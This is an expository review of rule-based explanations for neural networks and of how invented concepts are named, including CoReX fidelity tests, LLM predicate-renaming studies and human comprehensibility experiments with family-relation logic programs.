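In the rules that Aleph produces, concepts have numbers instead of names. The rule that covers the most photographs, 97, classifies a picture as a teapot if concept 27 is above concept 311. Another, which covers 89, requires concept 30 to be to the right of concept 9. A person then looks at the photographs in which each filter was most relevant and chooses a label for it, such as "handle".

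### Fidelity and switching concepts off

Finzel and colleagues also tested CoReX on Picasso faces, photographs of men and women from the Adience dataset, and samples of healthy and cancerous tissue. They repeated the learning step with Popper, another ILP system, using two settings.

They checked the concepts by switching off some of the network's filters. In one condition, they switched off only the filters below the relevance threshold. In the other, they also switched off the filters that appear in Aleph's rules. They measured the network's performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pictures assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of a class's members that the network finds).

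| Data | Filters in Aleph's rules | Fidelity, Aleph | Fidelity, Popper | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters off too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces (test) | 31 of 512 | 0.998 | 0.846–0.890 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Adience, women (test) | 10 of 512 | 0.998 | 0.995–1.000 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots | 10 of 512 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous tissue (test) | 7 of 2,048 | 0.998 | 0.994–1.000 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

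The fidelity figures are close to perfect, but the paper appears to score the rules on the same pictures from which Aleph learned them. It gives separate rules for the networks' training and test pictures, and "test" means only that the network had not seen the pictures in training. When an example fits no general rule, Aleph can also add it to the explanation as a special case, which makes high scores easier to reach. On the Picasso test faces, Aleph's broadest rule covers only 62 of 250 normal faces, whereas the 2021 method described them with one rule.

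The Adience result is better evidence that the rules follow the network. The network misclassified 57 of 400 test photographs, so rules that perfectly described the true classes would have a fidelity of only 0.86. Aleph's rules agreed with the network on all but one photograph.

Part of this agreement may be circular, however, because the conditions include the sign of each filter's relevance, which is computed from the network's output score. A rule that tests for positive relevance may therefore partly depend on the answer it is supposed to predict. This could be why Popper, in one of its settings, needed only two or three filters to match the network on almost every picture in three of the four datasets. Using relevance also limits what readers can do with a rule, because they can see whether a teapot has a handle but not whether the handle has positive relevance. A fair test would apply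 the rule using only what is visible, as data-grounded fidelity does for graph networks.

Switching filters off tests whether the network depends on the concepts in the rules, which agreement cannot show. The network clearly depends on them for the Picasso faces, where switching off 31 more filters reduced F1 from 0.99 to 0.67. On the teapots, switching off all ten filters in the rules changed nothing. The network evidently had enough information elsewhere to recognise every teapot, so this test gives no support for the example that best illustrates the method.

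F1 fell by more than 0.01 in four of the paper's ten runs, fell by less in three and stayed the same in three. Finzel and colleagues consider this strong support for their hypothesis, but the comparison lacks a control. The filters in the rules were already relevant, so an informative control would be to switch off the same number of relevant filters that aren't in the rules.

### What experts preferred

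Finzel and colleagues asked four people with experience in birdwatching, species identification or bird photography to rank explanations of a network that distinguished similar species. The 64 explanations, half about sparrows and half about blackbirds, were of four kinds: a heatmap, a verbal rule, a combination of the two and an official description of the species. The experts ranked the combination and the official description as more useful than the heatmap or the rule alone.

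Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.70 for the sparrows but only 0.18 for the blackbirds. The preference for the combined explanation is also unsurprising, because it contains everything in the other two explanations of the network. The official description, which scored well, doesn't explain the network. The experts judged usefulness for telling birds apart, and no one measured whether they could predict the network's output or classify new birds more accurately.

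Rabold's dissertation reports another study of preferences, in which the rules did not come from a network. For family relations, participants rated a general rule as more helpful than an example for understanding the concept (4.97 versus 4.52 out of 5). For drawings of arches made of blocks, they rated an example higher than the rule (4.70 versus 4.45). Verbal rules about visual subjects may therefore need accompanying pictures.

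### When the label doesn't fit the signal

A rule can match a network's predictions even if the names in it are wrong. Suppose the filter labelled "handle" really responds to the gap between the handle and the pot. In ordinary photographs the gap is right next to the handle, so "the spout is to the right of the handle" holds in the same pictures whether the filter detects the handle or the gap. The rule's fidelity is the same in both cases, but the explanation misleads anyone who wants to know how the network will classify a teapot with a solid handle.

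Detection errors can also make a good rule look bad. If a rule needs three parts, and a detector finds each one independently in 90% of pictures, it will find all three in only 73%. Fidelity reflects errors in both the rule and the detectors, so the detectors' accuracy should be reported separately.

Rabold and colleagues provide one for the 2021 method. They compare the area a detector marks with the area it should have marked, using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect detector scores 1. The averaged detectors scored 0.23 for the nose in AlexNet and 0.35 for the eyes in VGG16. If two areas of equal size score 0.23, their overlap is 37% of each area.

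The rules work anyway because they use only the centre of each area. A detector that marks an area four times as large as the nose, with the nose in the middle, scores 0.25 and still gives the right position. But a detector that marks a strip of cheek beside the nose could get a similar score while giving the wrong position. Rabold and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the coarse resolution of the network's inner maps. For this purpose, it would be more direct to measure how often a recorded relation, such as "the nose is above the mouth", is true of the picture.

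CoReX has no comparable figure, since a person assigns the labels after looking at sample pictures. It also assumes that each filter stands for one concept. Net2Vec, an earlier work cited in Rabold's dissertation, found that networks spread a visual concept over several filters, and the 2021 detectors combine filters for this reason. If "handle" is spread over many filters, switching off a few of them should have little effect, as happened with the teapots.

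The threshold for relevance causes another kind of detection error. Aleph's rules agreed with the network on 330 of the 331 photographs of teapots and vases. In the paper's example of a disagreement, the network recognised a teapot but the rules did not, because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts for that photograph. A reader of the explanation would wrongly conclude that the spout was missing, when it only had low relevance.

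CoReX lets a user correct the explanation. In the Adience data, one rule relied on an artefact at the border of the photograph. After a user prohibited this concept, Aleph found other rules that covered all but one unusual picture. This corrects the surrogate but not the network, which may still respond to the border. Removing the concept could therefore hide a real fault. Switching off the corresponding filter would change the network, but the change would apply to every picture.

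Other replies concern where the labels come from. Rabold and colleagues suggest starting with a much larger set of concepts and having the ILP system discard the irrelevant ones, or using a program to find the concepts. In Rabold's later method, SymMetric, the user labels the most important patches in just 4 of 20 similar pictures. The method then adjusts the similarity measure so that patches with the same label are close together, and searches the other pictures for similar patches. For cats, the adjustment raised the average similarity of the best match from 0.31 to 0.35 for eyes and from 0.33 to 0.34 for ears. These figures measure similarity to a concept, not how often the method finds a real eye.

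*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) presents γILP, which needs no labelled parts. It groups image representations into clusters, learns rules over the clusters and interprets them afterwards. It performed well on artificial patterns of shapes, but learning rules with spatial information remains future work, so it doesn't yet address spouts and handles.

### Letting the rules classify

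HyDI uses rules instead of a neural network for 314 classes of molecules, and learns these rules from the molecules rather than from the network's outputs. Flügel and Mossakowski consider this approach infeasible for images, and note that the rules don't explain how the network works.

Averaged over all 1,808 classes, F1 was 0.731 for HyDI and 0.737 for the network alone. This small difference understates the loss from using rules, because HyDI still uses the network for 1,494 of the classes, where the scores are identical. On the 314 classes with rules, the average was about 0.66 for HyDI and 0.69 for the network. The loss was largest for a group of 24 classes, where F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.48. The smallest classes have only two or three positive examples for choosing between the rule and the network, so a rule may be chosen by luck.

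Some rules also fail because the background knowledge lacks the right predicate. A 6β-hydroxy steroid has a particular spatial arrangement at the sixth position of its ring structure, and no predicate describes this arrangement directly. One learned rule left the arrangement out. It matched every member of the class in the test data, but only 60% of the molecules it matched were members. Another rule used a related predicate that usually gives the right answer, but added an unnecessary condition about hydrogen on a neighbouring atom. It matched only members of the class, but missed a third of them.

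## Giving invented concepts a name

A program that groups conditions usually labels the result with a placeholder such as `inv1`. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, by Sha, Shindo and colleagues, describes a system that learns to recognise arrangements of objects in pictures, such as a check mark. The rule for the check mark relies on two invented concepts, `inv_pred3` and `inv_pred4`, whose labels don't indicate what they mean. The paper's introductory example of an invented concept, `blue_sphere`, has a label that makes its meaning clear.

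Renaming an invented concept such as `inv1` throughout a program doesn't change how the rules classify any object, so neither fidelity nor unfolding can show whether a name is good. The name matters only to readers, who will often use the top rule without going back to the definitions. A readable name can come from an expert, an existing ontology or a language model.

### Experts who name the concepts first

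Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, started with the names and worked towards the definitions. The main test was a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn, and Black has a king and a rook. It is White's move, and the pawn is one step from becoming a queen. The task is to decide whether White can force a win in each of the 209,718 legal positions. Structured induction, as Shapiro called the method, has four steps:

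1. A chess expert lists the properties that matter for judging a position.
2. A programmer writes code for the simple properties. The expert breaks the complicated ones down into further properties until all of those at the bottom are simple.
3. Working upwards from the bottom, a learning program builds a small decision tree for each complicated property, using examples that the expert has classified. The expert tries the tree on new examples and corrects it.
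4. The finished property gets a meaningful name and becomes a single condition in the tree above it.

Michie writes in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* that an expert can usually list the half-dozen or so tests that a case requires but cannot say how to combine them. The learning program works out how to combine them. In the chess problem, it defined eight intermediate concepts on top of 36 basic properties. Under the top rule, which fits in a few lines, White wins if the black rook can be captured safely, or if none of four obstacles is present, one of which is "a good delayed skewer threat". Without the intermediate concepts, the learner produced a single tree with 83 nodes, which Michie called "an end-game theory for Martians".

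Each concept in Shapiro's program has a question attached to its label, because labels such as `dblat` and `thrmt` are hardly clearer than `inv1`. The user sees `dblat` as "Is there a good delay because of a double attack threat?" The program prints these questions and their answers as it classifies a position. A question can be more precise than a one-word name, and the user can tell from the printed answers which concept is wrong. The rules learned from 325 examples misclassified 15 of the 209,718 positions. Shapiro corrected these errors in two hours, whereas comparable errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long.

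Structured induction builds a new classifier, but it could also explain an existing one if that classifier supplied the top-level class of each example. It is harder to find an expert who already has suitable concepts. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) took a long winning line from a more difficult endgame and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly.

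Other systems propose a concept and have a person name it. One is CIGOL, described in Muggleton and Buntine's 1988 paper *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution*. Muggleton (1987), in *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction*, applied an earlier system to Shapiro's endgame, and the chess expert Ivan Bratko found the new concepts meaningful. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion, and a short name for a meaningful concept may still not convey its exact definition to someone else.

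### Names from an existing ontology

An ontology is a formal catalogue of a field's concepts and how they are related, such as which are special cases of others. The name "diazole" in HyDI's explanation of pyrazoles came from such a catalogue. To name an invented concept this way, a program needs an entry with the same meaning. If a family ontology defines "parent" as "mother or father", the program can prove that the definition matches the invented concept. If the ontology gives only the word and its place in the hierarchy, somebody has to compare the members of the two concepts. Many invented concepts will have no matching entry, such as MaxRefactor's `aux`, which holds for any two cars where one is short and the other closed.

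Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) use an ontology for a related purpose in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. Their program, Trepan Reloaded, extends Trepan, which builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. When choosing which feature to test next, Trepan Reloaded considers how informative each feature is and also favours features that the ontology links to more general concepts.

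In a user study, Confalonieri and colleagues compared trees from the two programs by measuring how quickly and correctly participants responded, how easy they found the trees, how confident they were, and how similar their free-text answers were. The trees from Trepan Reloaded were significantly more understandable throughout, and they reproduced the network's predictions almost as well.

This is better evidence than an expert's approval because it includes whether people answered correctly. However, it concerns which features a tree tests, not what to call a group of conditions. Trepan Reloaded doesn't invent concepts, and its trees differ from Trepan's in more than their wording, so the study cannot show the effect of naming a concept.

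### Names from a language model

In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) removed the names of some or all predicates from sets of rules and asked seven language models to supply new ones. Each model answered the same request three times and then chose the best of its own suggestions. Four of the models then scored all the chosen names. A correct and precise name received 1 point, a name that was too general "but still correct" received 0.5, and a wrong one received 0. Fourteen people also scored most of the names on the same scale.

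The models, which are old by now, were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Command R+, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and FalconMamba 7B. The last three are small enough to run on modest hardware. Gentili and colleagues ran most of the experiments in January and February 2025. The table shows how many names they counted as correct.

| Case (concepts to name) | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini | Command R+ | Falcon3 | Llama | FalconMamba |
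|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthors (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Family relations (5) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Arithmetic (16) | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| "Parent" in a rule for grandparents (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Sibling" in a rule for cousins (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product and quotient (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coauthors rule was easy to name because its condition, that two researchers are authors of the same paper, contains the answer. The four larger models also did well on family relations, where Gemini's only mistake was to call cousins half-siblings. Some of the zeros occurred because models didn't follow instructions. In the arithmetic case, for example, FalconMamba only rewrote the rules with different letters.

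Only GPT-4o and o3-mini named the two missing operations in this rule:

`least_common_multiple(X, Y, Z) ← g(X, Y, V), greatest_common_divisor(X, Y, W), h(V, W, Z)`

Here `g` multiplies the two numbers and `h` divides the result by their greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, the product is 24 and the greatest common divisor is 2, so the least common multiple is 24 / 2 = 12. Six of the seven models named the same two operations correctly in the arithmetic case, where the input included the rules defining them. With the single rule, the models had to infer the operations from how the rule uses `g` and `h`. Folding always produces a definition along with the concept, so the arithmetic case is a better guide to how models would name concepts in an explanation.

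Most of these rules are textbook material that the models had probably seen in training. To get a newer example, Gentili and colleagues had the ILP system Popper learn which places are reachable on a road map. Popper invented a concept, `inv1`, that holds if a two-way or one-way road leads directly from one place to another. GPT-4o and o3-mini were no longer available to the researchers by then, so they used GPT-5, which suggested `direct_connection`. Gemini suggested a similar name, while Command R+ and Llama proposed `is_connected`.

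The mutagenesis data was the hardest case, with 24 chemical concepts to name. Gentili and colleagues report the names GPT-4o and o3-mini produced but did not score them, because scoring would require an expert. Some names are clearly right, such as `nitro_group_count` for the number of nitro groups. Others take knowledge of chemistry to judge. For benzene, o3-mini produced `aromatic_six_membered_ring`, but pyridine also has an aromatic ring of six atoms, one of them nitrogen. For a five-membered aromatic carbon ring, GPT-4o produced `cyclopentadiene_ring`, although cyclopentadiene is not aromatic.

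### How human and model judges compared

The 14 people scored every case except the road map and chemistry cases. Both they and the model judges scored the expected name highest for every family relation and for nearly all of the arithmetic cases. The table shows average scores for some of the names.

| Expected meaning | Suggested name | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | `parent` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
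| Parent | `ancestor` | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Product | `computeProduct` | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Product | `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Quotient | `divide` | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Quotient | `computeLcmFromGcd` | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Divisor | `isDivisor` | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Divisor | `isDivisible` | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The model judges gave higher scores to names that describe what an operation is for in this particular rule, whereas people preferred names for the operation itself. Names for the operation are more useful for an intermediate concept, because a name like `computeLcmFromGcd` stops making sense as soon as another rule uses the same division. The models did not simply score their own suggestions higher, since GPT-4o gave its own `computeProduct` only 0.5 and Gemini's longer name 1.

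For "divisor", the model judges got the direction of the relation wrong. 3 is a divisor of 12, but 12 is divisible by 3. The researchers' marking is also questionable, since they counted o3-mini's `divides` as wrong, although "3 divides 12" means the same as "3 is a divisor of 12".

People were also lenient judges. Four of the 14 gave `ancestor` full marks as a name for "parent", and four more gave it half marks. The scoring scheme encourages this by treating a name that is too general as "still correct". But a person's grandmother is their ancestor and not their parent, so a reader who relies on the name will apply the rule to the wrong people.

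### Newer models

Ross King, who ranked the chemical predicates for the deep relational machines, says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that language models can propose meaningful names for invented predicates. The supporting evidence is *ADVENT*, which tested seven newer models, including GPT-5-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5. The models invented the concepts themselves, so each name came with a definition.

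The examples were poker hands disguised as trains. Each card became a car, its suit became the car's shape, its rank became a load number, and each type of hand became a direction of travel. When asked about the data, a model described it as a trains puzzle, so the disguise worked. The models received five positive and two negative examples at a time and proposed concepts, which the ILP system Aleph then used to learn a rule. On its own, Aleph learned none of the nine types of hand from descriptions without fixed card positions.

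| Check on the proposed concepts | Correct rules learned |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The model reviews its own proposal | 73% |
| A logic engine runs the definition on examples | 80% |

These figures measure whether the definitions are useful for learning. The logic engine reports which examples a definition covers, and the result would be the same even if the concept had a nonsensical name. The published names were also translated back into poker terms for readability, so they are not exactly what the models wrote.

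Judged by their definitions, the published names are good but not perfect. To recognise a straight, one model defined:

`has_consecutive_ranks(H) ← min_rank(H, A), max_rank(H, B), B = A + 4, not has_duplicate_rank(H)`

This works for five cards, since five different ranks that span only four steps must be consecutive. But a two-card hand with a 3 and a 7 also satisfies the definition. And because aces count as 1 in the data, the definition excludes 10, jack, queen, king, ace, which poker players consider consecutive. Aleph had to learn a separate rule for that hand.

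The label on a learned rule can also mislead. In the paper's example, a hand is "one pair" if `has_duplicate_rank` holds, but that is also true of three of a kind and a full house, so the rule means "at least one pair". The experiment could not expose this mismatch because the negative examples for each type of hand came only from lower-ranked hands.

### When the rule is exact and the name is wrong

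The same problem can arise in the four-condition train rule, which grouped two of its conditions into one concept:

`group_a(X) ← has_short_car(X), has_closed_car(X)`

Some trains that meet this concept's definition have no small enclosed car, so "has a small enclosed car" is an inaccurate name for it, even though it sounds natural.

| Cars in the train | Definition holds | "Has a small enclosed car" |
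|---|---|---|
| One short closed car | yes | yes |
| One short open car, one long closed car | yes | no |
| Two short open cars | no | no |
| One long closed car | no | no |

The name is wrong in the same way as the shared-variable error, but in English rather than in logic. The fold is still exact. But if the second train also has a three-wheeled car and a triangular load, the rule classifies it as eastbound, while a reader who trusts the name will say westbound. "Has a short car and a closed car" would be accurate, but it is no shorter than the two conditions it replaces.

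A direct way to find such errors is to compare the cases that people accept under the name with the cases that the definition accepts. Readers see the name without the definition and say which of a set of trains it describes. A program applies the definition to the same trains. The comparison gives two error rates:

- the share of cases accepted by the definition that readers reject, which is high if the name is too narrow
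- the share of cases accepted by readers that the definition rejects, which is high if the name is too broad

Suppose 40 of 100 trains satisfy `group_a`, and 25 of those have a short closed car. Readers who take the name "has a small enclosed car" literally will accept only those 25. They agree with the definition on 85 of the 100 trains, but they reject 15 of the 40 trains that the concept covers, or 37.5%.

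The name `ancestor` for "parent" fails in the other direction because it is too broad. A family of one child, two parents and four grandparents has six parent–child pairs and ten ancestor–descendant pairs. Readers going by the name would accept all ten, and four of those (40%) would be wrong. Swapped names are easier still to catch. Llama called even numbers odd and odd numbers even, a mistake readers could find by checking a single number.

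The choice of cases matters here as much as it does for fidelity. If every train in the sample with a short car and a closed car happens to have a car that is both, the bad name will get a perfect score. Where the name can be written as a rule, a program can search for trains that satisfy either that rule or the concept's definition, but not both, and show them to readers. These readers should not have chosen the name themselves, since the name is meant for people who didn't.

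Shapiro's third step comes closest to this check. The expert classified new positions for each named concept, and any disagreement with the learned tree led to a correction. But the expert already knew the name's intended meaning, and the purpose was to repair the definition, not to learn how other people would understand the name. Gentili and colleagues asked judges for their opinion of each name but did not have them apply it to cases. *ADVENT* tested definitions on cases without involving readers.

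## Experiment: family relations with and without an extra concept

An expert's opinion of an explanation doesn't show whether readers can use it. Michie thought that researchers should judge machine learning partly by what people understand of its results, and proposed three criteria in 1988. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, summarise them:

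- **Weak:** the system uses sample data to improve its performance on later data.
- **Strong:** it can also "communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form".
- **Ultra-strong:** the communication is also "operationally effective", which means that the user has to understand what the system learned and what follows from it.

A neural network that learns to sort trains meets the weak criterion. An ILP system that learns the rule about short closed cars also meets the strong one. Whether it meets the ultra-strong criterion depends on the rule's readers, so only an experiment can show whether it does.

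Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, give the last criterion a more definite form. People must perform better after the system teaches them its rule than they would after studying the training examples alone. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write this as a difference between two randomly chosen groups:

effect of the explanation = mean score with the explanation − mean score with only the examples

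The effect must be positive and too large to attribute to chance. The criterion compares an explanation with examples alone, so a flat explanation can meet it just as well as a structured one. To test whether grouping helps, researchers have to compare flat and structured versions of the same rule. Muggleton, Schmid and their co-authors ran one experiment for each comparison.

### Measuring comprehensibility

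Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program, for a given population, as the mean accuracy with which its members can use the program to classify new cases. They study it briefly beforehand and don't see it again, and the cases are a random sample from the program's domain. The model for this is the reading test that schoolchildren take, where a child reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require inference. Here the passage is a logic program with some facts:

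```
p(A, B) ← p1(A, C), p1(C, B)
p1(A, B) ← father(A, B)
p1(A, B) ← mother(A, B)
father(john, mary)
mother(mary, harry)
```

The question is whether `p(john, harry)` is true. It is, because John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. A reader can work this out step by step without noticing that `p` means "grandparent" and `p1` means "parent", but noticing it makes the answer obvious.

The definition comes with four other measures: how long people study the program, how often they give a predicate its correct everyday name, how long they take to name it, and the length of the program. Length is the number of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in the program. Every atom in the family programs has one predicate and two variables, so the length is three times the number of atoms.

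The researchers expected people who understood a program to answer quickly and correctly, and people who could name it to score higher. They also expected that shorter programs would be easier and that names given slowly would more often be wrong.

### Four relations and eight conditions

Schmid and colleagues first tried the materials on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London. Thirteen answered every question correctly. About a third made notes on the question sheets, and some of these notes showed that students had worked out names for the predicates before answering, without being asked.

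The main experiment took place in April 2016 with cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken at least one course in the logic programming language Prolog. Of the 87 who started, three did not finish. The researchers excluded another six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, which left 78.

Each student worked through programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, always in that order. Each program used the name `p` for its target relation, so students had to work out what it meant. Students answered seven questions per program. Five asked whether the relation held between two people, such as `p(bill, bob)`, and two asked who stood in the relation to a given person. The score was the number of correct answers.

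The experiment varied three things:

- **Familiar or meaningless names.** Half of the conditions used `father`, `mother` and first names. The others used `q1`, `q2` and two-letter strings such as `aa`.
- **With or without the extra concept.** Each student saw two of the four programs with a concept for "parent" and two without it.
- **Naming before or after.** Students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p`, and for the extra concept if there was one, either before or after the seven questions.

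The procedure did not quite follow the definition. The program and the facts appeared again with the first question, so students did not have to answer it from memory. The questions were also a fixed set about one family tree, not a random sample of new cases. The scores therefore measure how well students could apply a program to a family they had in front of them, which is easier than the task in the definition.

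### What the extra concept changed

The extra concept shortens some of the programs much more than others. The table gives the programs' sizes and the average score for each relation. These averages are calculated from the published averages for smaller groups of students, and they include both students who saw the program with the concept and students who saw it without.

| Relation | Atoms without the concept | Atoms with the concept | Mean score out of 7 |
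|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 | 4.2 |

The researchers predicted that the concept would help most with great-grandparent, as it should if shorter programs are easier. They found a difference for that relation in only one of the four combinations of names and naming order, where the names were meaningless and students named the relation after answering the questions. There, the concept raised the estimated score by 1.59 questions (p = 0.09). A difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if the concept had no effect, which is above the usual 5% limit for calling a result significant.

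This is weak evidence, even for an effect in that one condition. If the concept had no effect, the chance that at least one of four independent comparisons would reach p = 0.09 is 1 − 0.91⁴, or 31%. The groups were also small, with 78 students split across eight conditions, or about ten in each. The 95% confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from a loss of about a quarter of a question to a gain of almost three and a half questions.

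Schmid and colleagues attribute the pattern to this condition being the hardest. The students had no familiar names to help them, and nobody had prompted them to think about what the program meant before they answered. That is plausible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. If an extra concept helps because readers recognise it as "parent", it should help more when its definition mentions mothers and fathers than when it mentions `q1` and `q2`.

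On the grandfather problem, the effect of the concept depended significantly on whether the names were familiar (p = 0.017). The discussion of the results doesn't address this, although grandfather is the only relation for which the concept makes the program longer.

The introduction to the earlier paper nevertheless states that comprehensibility is "positively correlated" with how much more compact new predicates make descriptions. The results don't support so general a claim. The paper's table of hypotheses and Muggleton's lecture slides, *Inductive Programming* (2024), both list this hypothesis as partially confirmed, but even that seems to overstate the evidence.

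### Are shorter programs easier?

The experiment gives little support to the idea that a shorter program is easier to understand. Great-grandparent was close to an ideal case for this idea, because the concept removes three-quarters of the atoms and everyone already knows what a parent is. Comparing the relations doesn't support it either, since students scored highest on the relation with the longest flat program and lowest on ancestor, whose flat program has fewer than a third as many atoms.

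The fixed order makes these comparisons between relations unreliable, because students may have improved with practice over the first three problems and been tired or bored by the fourth. Ancestor is also the only program that refers to itself, since it defines a person's ancestors as their parents and the parents of their ancestors. Counting atoms doesn't capture this. The winning rule in the East-West Challenge was also short and self-referential.

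Students who had meaningless names and no extra concept scored highest on the ancestor relation. Schmid and colleagues call this result astonishing, and they planned a follow-up with the problems in different orders.

Length may still make a difference. An average of 6.2 out of 7 on great-grandparent left little room for improvement, and the groups were too small to detect a moderate effect. The eight flat rules are also unusually regular. A student who notices that they list every combination of mothers and fathers can stop reading after three or four, but would have to read all eight if they were unrelated rules about molecules.

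A program's difficulty may depend on how many alternatives it describes rather than on its length. Muggleton connects comprehensibility with the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people understand a sentence by building mental models of the situations it describes, and make mistakes when these models overload their working memory. "A and B" requires one model, "either A or B, but not both" requires two, and "not both A and B" requires three. On this view, the flat great-grandparent program is hard because it describes eight separate lines of descent, not because it has 32 atoms. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, since a concept for "parent" reduces both the alternatives and the atoms.

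The results probably also depend on experience. The Imperial students, who knew Prolog better, answered most questions correctly in every condition and gained nothing from the concept or from familiar names. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the effects might be stronger, or different, for beginners.

### Students who found the right name

The clearest result was that students who gave `p` a correct name answered more questions correctly than students who gave it a wrong one. The difference was significant on all four problems (p < 0.001 for each).

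| Relation | Correct name: students | Mean score | Wrong name: students | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining four to seven students per problem gave no name, and they scored lowest. Wrong names for grandparent were often too narrow, such as "grandfather", while wrong names for ancestor were typically too broad, such as "related".

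The experiment cannot establish that finding a name helps people understand a program, because the researchers did not decide who would find the right name, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A student who is good at Prolog will probably name the relation correctly and answer the questions correctly, even if neither helps with the other. For students who named the relation last, answering seven questions about `p` may have helped them work out what it means. A correct name was clearly not essential, since the 46 students who misnamed grandfather still answered about five of the seven questions correctly.

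The researchers randomly chose which students had to name the relation first. If thinking of a name improves understanding, these students should have done better, but the instruction had no general positive effect on scores. This counts against the causal reading, though not decisively. Students told to find a name may not have found the right one, and students in the other group may have named the predicates unprompted, as some had in London.

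The correlation between time and score has a similar problem. It was −0.38, so students who took less time tended to score higher, and time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. Muggleton and colleagues take this as confirmation that quick, correct answers are a sign of comprehension, but differences in ability would produce the same correlation. This result does rule out carelessness among the fast students.

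Students who named a relation correctly tended to answer faster than those who didn't, except with ancestor, but the difference was significant in only a few conditions. The researchers therefore suggest that when a user is slow to name a predicate, the program could show examples of it, such as by highlighting pairs of ancestors and descendants in the family tree.

There is stronger evidence that familiar names had a causal effect, because the researchers assigned the names. Students who saw `father` and `mother` had higher average scores on all four problems than students who saw `q1` and `q2`. The difference was significant for grandfather (1.55 questions, p = 0.03) and just short of significance for great-grandparent (1.12 questions, p = 0.069).

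However, these were names for the given predicates and for the people in the tree. The invented concept was called `p1` in every condition, so the experiment didn't compare `p1` with `parent`. Familiar names also let students use what they know about families. Students who work out that Bill is Bob's grandfather know that Bob isn't Bill's grandfather, but names like `aa` and `ab` don't help them in this way. The experiment therefore can't show how much a good name for an intermediate concept helps.

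### Learning a rule from examples or reading it

The second experiment, in December 2016, tested the ultra-strong criterion. The participants were 43 undergraduates at Osnabrück who knew Prolog well but had not studied ILP. In a task made to look like chemistry, they read a list of reactions of two types, where `q1(ab, ac)` means that reaction `q1` turns substance `ab` into substance `ac`. They also had test results for ten pairs of substances, five of which were "exothermic" and five of which were not.

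The chemical reactions were invented by giving the family tree meaningless names, and "exothermic" meant "grandparent". For instance, `exothermic(ac, an)` holds because `q2` turns `ac` into `ag` and `q1` turns `ag` into `an`. The negative examples included pairs that were one step apart, three steps apart or in reverse order.

The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. In the first, 22 students studied the examples, tried to state the rule, and answered seven questions like those in the family experiment. They then saw the rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned and answered seven more questions. The other 21 instead did an unrelated task of similar length before seeing the learned rules.

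Only one of the 22 students stated the rule correctly from the examples. Nine did not try, and the other twelve got it wrong. One wrote

`exothermic(X, Y) ← q2(X, Z), q1(Z, Y)`

which is true of only two of the five positive examples.

| Group | Shown | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First group, before | Examples only | 1.76 |
| First group, after | Learned rules | 5.24 |
| Second group | Learned rules | 4.33 |

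The first group's averages leave out the student who found the rule and had full marks both times. Including this student would change the averages to about 2.0 and 5.3. The first group's improvement was significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between the two groups after reading the rules was not significant (p = 0.119).

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 overstates what the rules contributed, because these students had already studied the examples and answered a set of questions before the second test. In their definition, Ai and colleagues instead compare the second group with the first group's earlier score, which avoids this problem and gives an effect of 2.57 questions. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives t = 3.7, so this effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

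The score of 1.76 is also lower than the average of 3 that students would get by guessing every answer. They would average 2.5 on the five true-or-false questions and a total of 0.5 on the other two. Many students presumably chose "don't know" instead, which earned nothing, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Both averages after reading the rules are above 3, so the students did learn something from them, though perhaps less than the difference suggests.

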